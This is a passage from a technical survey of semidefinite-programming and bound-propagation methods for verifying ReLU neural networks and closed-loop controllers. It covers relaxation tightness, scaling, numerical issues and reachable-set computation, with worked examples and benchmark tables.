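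1 − y = ⅕(1 − y)²(x + 5) + y²(1 − x) + ⅘y(1 − y)² + ⅕(y − x).

The two sides of the identity are equal whenever y = 0 or y = x, and the output y of a ReLU with input x always satisfies one of these. Every term on the right is non-negative for inputs in the interval, so y ≤ 1. Semidefinite programming can find such identities, but the number of unknowns grows quickly with the order.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, keep the problem small by giving each group of neurons that share inputs its own polynomials. Their July 2026 theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. After removing the neurons that are always on or always off, they require that:

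- each remaining neuron shares inputs with at most one other;
- the shared inputs enter both neurons of a pair through the same weighted sum, up to a factor;
- each neuron in a pair can still be on or off, whatever values the shared inputs take;
- the output depends on the inputs of a pair, apart from the ReLU values, only through the weighted sums that the neurons use.

Under these conditions, order 2 gives the exact maximum. In one example, two neurons have pre-activations ½u₁ + u₂ and −½u₁ + u₃, so they share only u₁, and all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The network also has a third neuron with its own input and a fourth that is always on. The network's largest output is 6.5. The order-2 program for the pair reproduced the exact value, with an error of about 10⁻⁸ in the coefficients of the identity.

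The single-neuron step of the proof comes from the 2025 results, but without their midpoint condition. The identity above confirms that order 2 is exact for at least one interval that violates this condition. The theorem does not apply to the two-neuron network with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because its neurons combine the same two inputs in different ways. It also leaves open the case of a neuron that shares inputs with several others, which is usual in a fully connected layer.

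### Products of non-negative quantities

Multiplying known inequalities in pairs can exclude false averages with less computation. For each neuron, let s = y − z be the amount by which the output exceeds the pre-activation. In a real run, y and s are both non-negative and at least one of them is zero. Products such as y₁s₂ and s₁s₂ must be non-negative too.

DeepSDP's constraint on a pair of neurons is already a combination of two such products. Since yᵢsᵢ = 0 for each neuron,

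(yᵢ − yⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) = yᵢsⱼ + yⱼsᵢ.

The constraint requires this sum to be non-negative, but one product can be negative if the other is large enough to offset it. Requiring each product to be non-negative is therefore stronger. The pair constraint also does not restrict sᵢsⱼ.

In the two-neuron example, s₁s₂ equals −0.207 at both points of the false average. Adding the constraint s₁s₂ ≥ 0 excludes this average and lowers the bound from 2.414 to 2.309, but other false averages remain. The example has eight non-negative quantities: y₁, y₂, s₁, s₂ and the distances of x₁ and x₂ from their upper and lower limits. Requiring the product of every pair to be non-negative lowers the bound to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162. This bound certifies a limit of 2.2, which the original test could not do, but it is still above the true maximum of 2.

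Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) show in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that the gap disappears if G must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices ξξᵀ in which every entry of every ξ is non-negative. The entries of ξ now include y and s for each neuron and the slacks of the input constraints. If the average of ys is zero and ys is never negative, then ys is zero at every point, so each point obeys the ReLU rule. The first point in the table could not appear in such a sum, because its s₁ is −0.293.

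The points must also obey the network's linear equations, which link each neuron to the layer before it. An equation a·ξ = b that holds on average can fail at individual points, so Brown and colleagues also require the average of (a·ξ)² to be b². Then a·ξ has zero variance and equals b at every point. This argument works for any positive semidefinite G, but complete positivity matters for inequalities because it guarantees that every point has non-negative slacks.

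Their completely positive program has the same optimal value as the original verification problem. They also prove that the formulation is minimal, meaning that dropping any constraint misrepresents the network. The program is convex, and all its constraints are linear except complete positivity, which is therefore the only source of difficulty. Even checking whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

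A sequence of semidefinite programs approximates this condition increasingly closely, with each program taking more computation than the last. The first is the doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires G to be positive semidefinite with non-negative entries but does not require the individual vectors ξ to have non-negative entries. For matrices with up to four rows, this is equivalent to complete positivity. A larger matrix can satisfy the relaxation without being completely positive, because a product can be non-negative on average and negative at one of the points. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation includes all the pairwise products above, so its bound is at most 2.162.

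### Solving the doubly non-negative relaxation in low-rank form

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tried to make this relaxation practical for larger networks. They replace the full n-by-n matrix G with YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and only two columns. YYᵀ is always positive semidefinite, and the number of unknowns grows in proportion to n instead of n². In terms of averages, the method searches only for false solutions made of two points. If the relaxation is exact, a single point is enough.

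The new problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum. When the aim is to bound the largest output, a local maximum may lie below the true maximum, and a verifier that uses it as the bound could pass an unsafe network. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for multipliers that prove the solution is globally optimal. These multipliers must make a certificate matrix positive semidefinite, as in the original feasibility test.

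For earlier low-rank methods, the local solution usually determined its multipliers uniquely, so they were simple to check. The added non-negativity constraints allow many valid choices of multipliers, and the ones the solver returns may fail to certify an optimal solution. Zhang and colleagues search the valid choices for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix. If this eigenvalue is non-negative, the solution is globally optimal.

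The tests used random ReLU networks with two inputs between −1 and 0.1, and weights and biases between −1 and 1. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the new method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the 2018 relaxation left considerable gaps. In further tests with wider and deeper networks, the 2018 bounds became looser with size, but the new method stayed within 10⁻⁴ of the exact answer in most cases. It found the optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. That relaxation was exact in all but two cases, so most misses came from local optima. The certificate check never accepted a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of queries, the bound was correct but the search for a certificate ran out of time.

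These results are encouraging for small networks with random weights, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is also exact for larger, trained networks. Their certificate search is a semidefinite program of the same dimension as the relaxation they set out to avoid, so the method does not yet provide certified bounds for networks as large as its fast first step can handle. A search could stop at the first valid certificate it finds, so a method that needs less computation may be possible.

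### Splitting into cases

If a gap remains, one can split the problem by whether an undecided neuron is on or off, and bound each case separately. Take the two-neuron network and the limit y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.2 once more, this time without the additional products:

1. If the first neuron is off, y₁ = 0, and the test proves a bound of 2.
2. If it is on, y₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the best provable bound is 2.309, which is too high.
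3. Split the second case by the state of the second neuron. If it is on, the sum is 2x₁. If it is off, the sum is x₁ + x₂. Both are linear functions, and the test proves the exact bound of 2 for each.

If all three tests succeed, the limit holds, because together they cover every input. In each case, one should substitute the known linear formula for the neuron instead of only adding the equation y = z. Brown and colleagues' argument about variance shows that an equation can hold on average and still fail at individual points.

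This procedure is a form of branch and bound. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) combines it with a semidefinite relaxation. Splitting on every undecided neuron always closes the gap for a ReLU network with a bounded polyhedral input set, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Verifiers based on linear bounds use the same procedure, and Zhang and colleagues describe splitting as these verifiers' standard remedy for a loose relaxation. A semidefinite relaxation takes much longer to solve for each case, but its tighter bounds can settle a case without further splits. In the two-neuron example with the limit at 2.5, the semidefinite test passes without the split that the linear method needs.

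## Network size, depth and solving time

The solving time of a feasibility test depends mainly on the size of its matrix and the number of multipliers. The matrix has one row for each input, each hidden neuron and the constant, so an aircraft network with 300 neurons needs just over 300 rows. When the inputs are bounded by a box, a ReLU network with n neurons has 3n multipliers for single neurons and one for each input. For the aircraft network, adding constraints on pairs of neurons raises the total from about 900 to about 45,750.

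### Why the solving time grows so fast

Most semidefinite solvers use an interior-point method, which approaches the best multipliers in a few dozen steps while keeping every matrix strictly inside its permitted region. Each step solves a system of linear equations, with one equation per multiplier. The system has 810,000 coefficients for 900 multipliers and 2.1 billion for 45,750. Those 2.1 billion coefficients take up about 17 gigabytes, and the solver has to process them again at every step. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for n neurons, time generally grows as n⁶ and memory as n⁴, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

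DeepSDP's own solving times, now several years old, grew less steeply. Fazlyab and colleagues measured them on a personal computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, for the same random networks on which they compared the bounds. The times are averages in seconds:

| Hidden layers | DeepSDP | 2018 semidefinite relaxation | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8.26 | 4.71 | 25.96 |
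| 3 | 34.18 | 31.20 | – |
| 4 | 78.95 | 94.74 | – |
| 5 | 164.63 | 207.77 | – |

DeepSDP's solving time grew slightly faster than the cube of the network's depth. At that rate, a network with 50 layers would take about three and a half days for each inequality, provided the solver did not run out of memory.

### Splitting the matrix along the layers

Without constraints on pairs of neurons, most entries of a deep network's matrix are zero. Each neuron's constraints involve only its own output, the outputs of the layer before it and the constant. Neurons two or more layers apart never appear in the same product, so the entries that link them are zero. *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2021) shows that using this pattern speeds up the computation considerably without losing accuracy.

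For example, the matrix for the single neuron with inputs between −1 and 1 had the rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1), acting on (x, y, 1). The zeros in two corners mean that no term multiplies x by the constant, so the matrix is the sum of two smaller ones, each with the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). One acts on (x, y) and the other on (y, 1), and each contributes −1 to the middle entry, −2. Each gives one of the two squares in −(x − y)² − (y − 1)².

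Whether such a split always exists depends on where the zeros are. The matrix can be drawn as a graph with a point for each row and a line between two points if the entry that links them may be non-zero. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbours on the loop. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. If the graph is chordal, the matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, one for each clique that is not part of a larger clique.

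For a half-space constraint, the split works as follows:

1. Leave out the constraints on pairs of neurons in different layers.
2. Form a block for each two consecutive layers, counting the inputs as a layer, and add the constant to every block.
3. Let the solver divide the entries that several blocks share, provided that the parts add up to the original entry.
4. Require each block to be negative semidefinite.

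Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, prove that a split of this kind is exact, even for safety conditions that multiply inputs by outputs. Because those conditions link the first layer to the last, Xue et al. add the last hidden layer to every block and then split most blocks again. They conjecture that this second split is also exact. A half-space constraint contains no such products, so the simple chain of blocks is already exact.

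The split has to leave out constraints on pairs of neurons in different layers, which can tighten the bounds. Such a constraint multiplies the output of one neuron by the pre-activation of the other, which fills in some of the zeros. Pairs within a layer preserve the zeros, but Fazlyab and colleagues found that those pairs did not tighten the bounds, while pairs across layers did. Xue and colleagues use no pairs in their main constraint because they take a published counterexample by Pauli and colleagues to rule them out. That counterexample concerns differences between two runs, however, and DeepSDP's pairs within one run are valid. The split is therefore exact only in comparison with the weaker version of DeepSDP.

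To test the method on deep networks, Xue and colleagues trained networks to predict how a cart with a pole on it moves in 0.05 seconds, then chained copies together to predict further ahead. Three copies of a network with four layers of 40 neurons have 480 neurons in total. At this size, DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a server with 692 gigabytes. With the double split, most blocks have only 81 rows, and the tests went up to 30 copies, or 4,800 neurons.

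Part of the improvement needed no splitting. When Xue and colleagues converted the original problem to its dual form before passing it to the solver, the solver often finished more than ten times faster, and on shallow networks this was faster than even the double split. They found this surprising. The unconverted form is probably slower because it has an equation for every entry of the matrix, about 118,000 for 485 rows, and the resulting system takes up more than 100 gigabytes, whereas the dual form has one equation per multiplier. The size of the matrix cannot be the whole explanation, because Fazlyab and colleagues had run DeepSDP on networks with 400 neurons on their 8-gigabyte computer.

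Splitting the matrix into blocks helps less when layers are wide, because each block contains two whole layers. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons make a block with 2,001 rows. The gain can still be large for moderate widths. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) reports that splitting cut the computation time by two orders of magnitude for a digit classifier with two layers of 64 neurons. Blocks that overlap heavily can take longer to solve than one larger block, because every shared entry needs an extra equation. COSMO, a solver described in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, can merge blocks automatically.

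### Depth and the loss of the interior

Smaller blocks do not remove a numerical problem that also grows with depth. An interior-point method works reliably only if the moment relaxation has a strictly feasible solution, a permitted matrix G whose eigenvalues are all positive. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that deep networks often have none. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, which they shrank to 5 by 5 pixels. For each case they computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of G can be:

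| Layers | Largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue | Cases the solver finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 98% |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% |
| 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% |
| 10 | about zero | 18% |
| 12 | about zero | 2% |
| 16 | about zero | 0% |

The percentages refer to this eigenvalue calculation, not to the verification itself. The solver used numbers with about 150 digits, so ordinary rounding does not explain the failures.

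Precomputed bounds on the neurons are one reason the smallest eigenvalue of G can be close to zero. If a neuron's output y lies between 0 and u, the test includes y(u − y) ≥ 0, which limits the average of y² to at most u². That average is a diagonal entry of G, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed any diagonal entry. A single neuron with u = 0.001 keeps the smallest eigenvalue at or below 10⁻⁶, and one with u = 0 prevents it from being positive. One can remove neurons that are known to be always off, but those with a small positive u remain.

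Normally some multipliers attain the best provable bound, and their size is limited. Without an interior, there may be no multipliers that attain it, and they can grow arbitrarily large as the solver approaches it. A neuron with u = 0 behaves like the sensor reading fixed at 3, for which no multiplier proved x ≤ 3. Proving y ≤ ε for this neuron takes a multiplier of at least 1/(2ε), which is 500 for ε = 0.001 and 500,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. For a box of inputs, every limit above the best bound still has a certificate, so if the minimisation fails on a deep network, a fixed, slightly higher limit is worth testing.

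Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images, this time measuring how often an ordinary-precision solver completed the verification problem:

| Method | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 relaxation, unchanged | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Layered relaxation of 2021, unchanged | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Drop the precomputed bounds on hidden neurons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
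| Allow an error of 0.01 in each ReLU equality | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Rescale the semidefinite program | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescale the network's weights | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Loosen the ReLU constraints with a leaky ReLU | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Together, the remedies solved 88% of the problems that the two older methods could not. Allowing errors in the ReLU equalities noticeably loosened the resulting bounds, while dropping the precomputed bounds had little effect on them. Ueda and colleagues go too far in concluding that the precomputed bounds do more harm than good, because they could compare the resulting bounds only on problems that every method solved, which leaves out nearly all the deep networks. On the interval from −5 to 1, a precomputed bound closed the gap for a single neuron. When Xue and colleagues bounded how strongly the cart-pole networks amplify their input, the test was infeasible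 without precomputed bounds. Since a certificate is valid either way, one can run the test both with and without them.

The cart-pole networks had up to 120 layers, far beyond the depth at which Ueda and colleagues' solver failed. Xue and colleagues used MOSEK, a commercial solver that Ueda and colleagues rejected because it accepts small violations of the constraints. MOSEK's results for such deep networks need a separate check before they count as proofs.

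### A valid bound from any multipliers

A safety proof needs a valid bound, which does not have to be the best one. Dathathri and colleagues use this freedom to avoid interior-point methods. Take any multipliers with the right signs, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the weighted matrix M. If λ is not positive, the test passes. If it is positive, ξᵀMξ can still be no larger than λ‖ξ‖². Precomputed bounds on the inputs and neurons limit ‖ξ‖² to some number R, so

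c·f(x) ≤ d + ½λR.

For the two-neuron network with the limit y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5, we can round the multipliers found earlier to 1.4 for both ReLU equalities, 1.7 for 1 − x₁² and 0.7 for 1 − x₂². With d = 2.4, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is about 0.0058, so the matrix is not negative semidefinite. But the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the neurons between 0 and 2, so R = 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 11. This proves y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.4 + 0.032 = 2.432, which is within the limit.

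The matrix inequality has now become part of the quantity to minimise, and only the sign conditions on the multipliers remain. Dathathri and colleagues solve this problem with a first-order method, which needs only slopes. Each step finds the eigenvector v of the largest eigenvalue, then changes the multipliers in the direction that lowers the bound. To find v, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by M, and each multiplication amounts to a few passes forward and backward through the network. The program never stores M, so its memory grows in proportion to n, and it runs on the graphics processors that people use for training. It can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. (The eigenvalue search approaches λ from below, so the final bound needs a safe estimate from above.)

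The tests used image classifiers that had not been trained to make verification easier. On MNIST, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, the method verified 88% of the images, compared with 1% for linear relaxations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it verified 40% with changes of up to 2/255, compared with 6% for linear relaxations.

Low-rank factorisation also saves memory by replacing G with YYᵀ, where Y has few columns, as the solver for the doubly non-negative relaxation does. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included a low-rank method from 2023 in a comparison on nine image classifiers. On a small MNIST network, the method verified 53% of 200 images, close to the 54% that withstood attack, but it took about 18 minutes per image. It was too slow for the other eight networks.

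### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN adds just one element of semidefinite programming to bound propagation. For each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, bound propagation encloses the graph between two lines, the chord above and a line of slope α below, with α between 0 and 1. Starting at the output, it substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. α-CROWN, a leading program of this kind, also optimises the slopes. The computation is fast, but it encloses each neuron separately.

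Bound propagation works badly when the input set is a Euclidean ball, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ, because it constructs its lines for the box around the ball. At the corners of that box, every coordinate is ρ from the centre at once, so in n dimensions the corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Chiu and colleagues illustrate the remedy with max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) on the unit disc. Over the surrounding square, the chords give an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. On the disc, a smaller constant is enough. Each neuron exceeds xᵢ/2 by exactly |xᵢ|/2, and for every λ > 0

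|xᵢ|/2 ≤ λxᵢ²/2 + 1/(8λ).

Adding the two inequalities and using x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 gives a bound with constant term λ/2 + 1/(4λ), which has a minimum of 0.707 at λ = 1/√2. The linear part, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is at most 0.707 on the disc, so the bound on the sum falls from 1.707 to 1.414, which is the true maximum.

λ is the multiplier on the ball constraint, as in the S-procedure. SDP-CROWN adds one such multiplier per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. They rely on experiments for other balls and deeper networks.

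The largest network tested by Chiu and colleagues classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. With a ball of radius 8/255 around each image, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, and two programs that add branching, β-CROWN and BICCOS, verified 5% and 6%. Attacks showed that no sound method could exceed 72.5%. But Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which also makes a simpler method competitive. That method, which multiplies the layers' largest stretching factors, verified 47.5% of the images almost instantly.

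Without such training, SDP-CROWN is much weaker. A layer's weights turn a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be far too wide in some directions. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted shape and optimise the slopes of the lines along with the constants. Doing this exactly would need a large matrix inequality at every step, so they replace it with a stricter condition that is easy to compute. In every row of a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries must be at most σ, which guarantees that no eigenvalue exceeds σ. They also rescale the rows to make this condition less strict.

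The 2026 paper reports these percentages of verified images:

| Network | Limit from attacks | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | Affine-image method with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, small Lipschitz constant | 72.5 | 6 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Small MNIST network, small Lipschitz constant | 50.5 | 39 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 98.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
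| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | 63.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |

The second row casts doubt on the low-rank result. That method verified 53% of the images for the small MNIST network, but only 50.5% withstood the newer attacks. According to the 2026 paper, the network and settings were the same. If the 200 images were also the same, at least five of the low-rank verifications were wrong. A solver that stops at a local optimum can produce such errors if its answer is not certified.

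Both papers test only image classifiers with Euclidean balls as input sets. Controller input sets are more often boxes, for which α-CROWN's bounding lines are already the best possible when each neuron is treated separately. SDP-CROWN may be more useful for ellipsoids, such as those Hu and colleagues used for the quadrotor, since its theorem extends to them. The affine-image method can be adapted to boxes, but its published tests do not include them.

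### Semidefinite tests, branching and small controllers

There is a strong case that semidefinite tests are seldom needed. According to Chiu and colleagues, bound propagation handles networks with millions of neurons, while full semidefinite relaxations become impractical above about 10,000. Their 2025 paper also notes that many of the highly ranked programs in the yearly verification competition use bound propagation. Its bounds are looser, but this matters less once branching splits the undecided neurons into cases, because each case takes little time. The semidefinite test is not always the better choice for small networks either. With one hidden layer, the exact solver in Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison was twenty times as fast as DeepSDP and had no gap in its bounds. The small double-integrator controller has 15 neurons and so at most 32,768 on-off patterns, which a computer can search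 easily.

For a single half-space constraint on a small ReLU network with a box of inputs, an exact solver is therefore usually the better first choice. It also returns a counterexample if the constraint is false. But with two hidden layers, the exact solver in the same comparison took three times as long as DeepSDP. Branching also relies on good bounds to rule out cases early. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added joint linear bounds on a few selected neurons to Marabou, an exact solver. Marabou then solved 49% more queries on MNIST networks, in 17% less time. Constraints that link neurons thus help exact solvers too, although these were linear and involved no semidefinite program.

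Controllers are often small enough that the growth in the semidefinite test's solving time matters little. The larger double-integrator controller that Fazlyab and colleagues tested has layers of 32 and 16 neurons. With two more neurons that clip the command, the test's matrix has 53 rows. The quadrotor controller, with 64 hidden neurons and six state variables, needs about 70 rows. The time per test still matters because checking a closed loop may require many calls to the verifier, as *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* points out. For example, bounding the double integrator's states in eight directions at each of six steps takes 48 tests.

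For these small networks, the main advantage of the semidefinite test is that it can handle a wider range of questions than a branching verifier. It treats ellipsoids directly and covers tanh networks, which no finite number of splits can describe exactly. It can also solve for an unknown ellipsoid and the multipliers together, whereas a branching verifier normally needs a fixed region to check.

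## Reachable sets and invariant sets of the closed loop

The tests so far bound a network's output, but in a closed loop the limits that matter usually apply to the plant's state. If the plant is linear, a slightly modified feasibility test can bound the next state, and repeating the test at each step bounds a whole trajectory.

### A linear plant inside the test

Let the plant be x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, where x⁺ is the next state and c is a known constant, such as the effect of gravity. A limit on the next state has the form a·x⁺ ≤ b. Substituting the plant's equation gives

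(aᵀA)x + (aᵀB)u ≤ b − a·c.

This inequality is linear in the state and the command, both of which the test can already extract from ξ. Hu and colleagues make the substitution in the matrix E_out, which now extracts the next state:

E_out ξ = (Ax + Bu + c, 1).

Only the target matrix S changes in the test. Its rows are (0, a) and (aᵀ, −2b), so its quadratic form is 2(a·x⁺ − b). For example, to bound the sum of position and velocity for the double integrator, we set a = (1, 1), and the quadratic form becomes 2(p + 2v + 1.5u − b).

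The plant's equation is exact, so it adds no relaxation gap, and it needs no extra rows or multipliers. A, B and c can change from one time step to the next, as long as the engineer knows them in advance.

### Clipping as two extra layers

An actuator with limits u_min and u_max clips any command outside them. Two ReLU layers, with one neuron per command in each, reproduce this exactly:

s = max(0, f(x) − u_min), r = max(0, u_max − u_min − s), u = u_max − r.

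With limits of −1 and 1, a network output of 3 gives s = 4, r = 0 and u = 1. An output of 0.4 gives s = 1.4, r = 0.6 and u = 0.4, so it passes unchanged. An output of −2 gives s = 0, r = 2 and u = −1.

DeepSDP and Reach-SDP both represent clipping with extra neurons. These neurons can widen the gap, as any added neurons can, so it is better to leave them out if precomputed bounds show that the network's output never reaches either clipping limit on the input set.

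### A scalar loop by hand

In the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, any nonzero state grows by half at every step without control. The controller has two neurons, y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x), and returns u = −y₁ + y₂. Since y₁ − y₂ = x, u is −x and the next state is x/2. The test has to establish this from the quadratic constraints.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is x⁺ ≤ 0.5. Then

2(x⁺ − 0.5) + ½(1 − x²) + 2y₂(−x − y₂) + 2(y₁ − x) = −½(x + 2y₂ − 1)².

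The multipliers are ½ on the interval constraint, 2 on the ReLU equality of the second neuron, and 2 on the inequality y₁ ≥ x. The right side is never positive, so x⁺ ≤ 0.5.

Replacing x with −x and swapping the two neurons turns this into a proof of x⁺ ≥ −0.5. Every state in [−1, 1] therefore moves to a state in [−0.5, 0.5]. This interval lies inside [−1, 1], so the same argument applies at every later step. Two small certificates thus prove that a state starting in [−1, 1] stays there forever.

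The proof works because the same test includes both the plant and the network. If we first bound the command separately, we get −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. Since 1.5x lies between −1.5 and 1.5, adding the two ranges gives −2.5 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 2.5, and the bound then grows at every step. This bound is loose because it allows u = 1 at x = 1, where the network returns −1.

### One step, a fixed horizon and all time

Facet tests on an input set X can prove that the state is safe one step later. If the next states are safe but some lie outside X, the tests don't prove safety at the step after that.

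A finite-horizon guarantee covers a fixed number of steps N and requires an enclosure of the reachable set at each step that lies within the limits. Engineers often add a goal set that must contain the last enclosure, and call the combination a reach-avoid property. For a discrete-time model, the guarantee holds only at the sampling instants.

A set E is positively invariant if every state in E moves to a state in E. If E also lies within the safety limits, any trajectory that starts in E is safe for all time. In the scalar loop, the interval [−1, 1] is such a set. For a polytope E, checking invariance takes one test per facet, with E as both the input set and the safe region.

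These guarantees can be combined. If every trajectory starting in X reaches an invariant set within N steps and stays safe on the way, then all of these trajectories are safe for all time, even if X is not invariant. It is also enough for all of them to be back in X after k steps, because they then keep passing through the same k enclosures.

A trajectory that reaches a goal set may not stay in it. In the Reach-SDP experiment, the double integrator's goal is the box with position and velocity both between −0.25 and 0.25. From the corner (0.25, 0.25), a control input u gives the next state (0.5 + 0.5u, 0.25 + u). The position stays in the box only if u ≤ −0.5, and the velocity only if u ≥ −0.5. The box is therefore invariant only if the controller returns exactly −0.5 at this corner. A trained network is very unlikely to do that, so a trajectory that reaches the box in six steps may well leave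 it at the seventh.

### Reach-SDP's recursion

Let R₀ be the set of initial states and Rₜ the true reachable set after t steps. Reach-SDP encloses R₁ in a polytope or an ellipsoid, uses this enclosure as the input set for the next step, and repeats this up to step N. This is sound because enlarging the input set never removes a possible next state, so if the enclosure at step t contains Rₜ, the one computed from it contains Rₜ₊₁.

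But each enclosure also contains some states that the loop never reaches, and the next step propagates those too. Propagation error and shape mismatch both add to this excess, and shape mismatch alone can make it grow without limit. For example, if a loop rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step and starts from a square of half-width 1, no state gets further than 1.41 from the origin. But if we enclose the rotated square in an upright square each time, the half-width grows by a factor of 1.41 per step and reaches 32 after ten steps. The eight directions that Hu and colleagues used for the double integrator would avoid this, because they include the normals to the rotated square's sides.

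The effect of the excess depends on the loop. Suppose the relaxation adds 0.1 to the half-width at every step. If the loop halves the state, as in the scalar example, a half-width of 1 shrinks to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over the first three steps and approaches 0.2 instead of zero. If the loop leaves distances unchanged, the half-width grows by 0.1 per step without limit. A controller that pulls all states strongly together is therefore easier to verify over a long horizon than one that doesn't, even if both are safe.

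A single test can also cover several steps. With a linear plant, every later state is a linear function of the initial state and the commands, so the test needs only one more copy of the network for each added step. For the small double-integrator controller, which has 17 neurons with clipping, a one-step test has 20 rows and a six-step test has 105. The six-step test preserves the link between each initial state and the later states it leads to, which the recursion discards after every step. However, a chain of six networks is six times as deep, and DeepSDP's bounds loosened quickly with depth on random networks. Enclosures from the recursion can be added to the larger test as extra constraints.

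### The double integrator and the quadrotor

Hu and colleagues tested the recursion on two simulated plants. For the double integrator, the network imitates an MPC with a ten-step horizon. In their plot, the eight-sided polytopes for the six steps fit closely around the exact reachable sets, and were tight enough to verify that the system stays within the limits and reaches the goal.

The quadrotor has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its equations are linear in the tangents of the pitch and roll angles, but not in the angles themselves, so Hu and colleagues use the tangents and the thrust as the commands. Gravity enters through the constant c. The training data came from 4,531 solutions of a nonlinear MPC problem with a horizon of 30 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

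The initial set was a small ellipsoid, with radii of 0.05 in position and 0.01 in velocity. At its centre, the vehicle is at 4.7 on the x axis and moving at 0.95 toward the position limit at 5, so it has to brake at once. Ten ellipsoids, one per step, enclosed the reachable sets. Hu and colleagues report verifying that the vehicle stays within the state limits and is inside a box of positions after one second.

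The published numbers are inconsistent, however. Every initial state has a y position of at least 4.65, and the goal box requires a y position of at most 3.5 one second later. Reaching the box requires an average speed of at least 1.15, but the stated limit on each velocity is 1. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, the experiment could have verified the goal and the position limits, but not the velocity limits.

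### The invariant box in the DeepSDP experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues looked for an all-time guarantee. Their plant resembles the double integrator but is unstable:

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + u and x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u.

Both state variables must stay between −5 and 5, and the command between −1 and 1. The controller has 48 hidden neurons and was trained on solutions to an MPC problem at 6,284 random states.

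Each candidate box, with both variables between −ε and ε, was tested by minimising the bound in each facet direction and checking whether the resulting polytope lay inside the box. Different values of ε have to be tried by hand, because ε multiplies the multipliers of the input constraints, and treating it as an unknown would make the inequality nonlinear. The largest invariant box found had a half-width of 0.65.

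This box covers only 1.7% of the area within the state limits, but no controller could keep the state within those limits from most of the remaining area. If x₂ is above 2.5, even the strongest opposing command, u = −1, gives a next value of 1.2x₂ − 0.5, which is larger than x₂, so x₂ keeps rising until it passes 5. Similarly, x₂ keeps falling until it passes −5 if it starts below −2.5. These two regions make up half of the permitted area.

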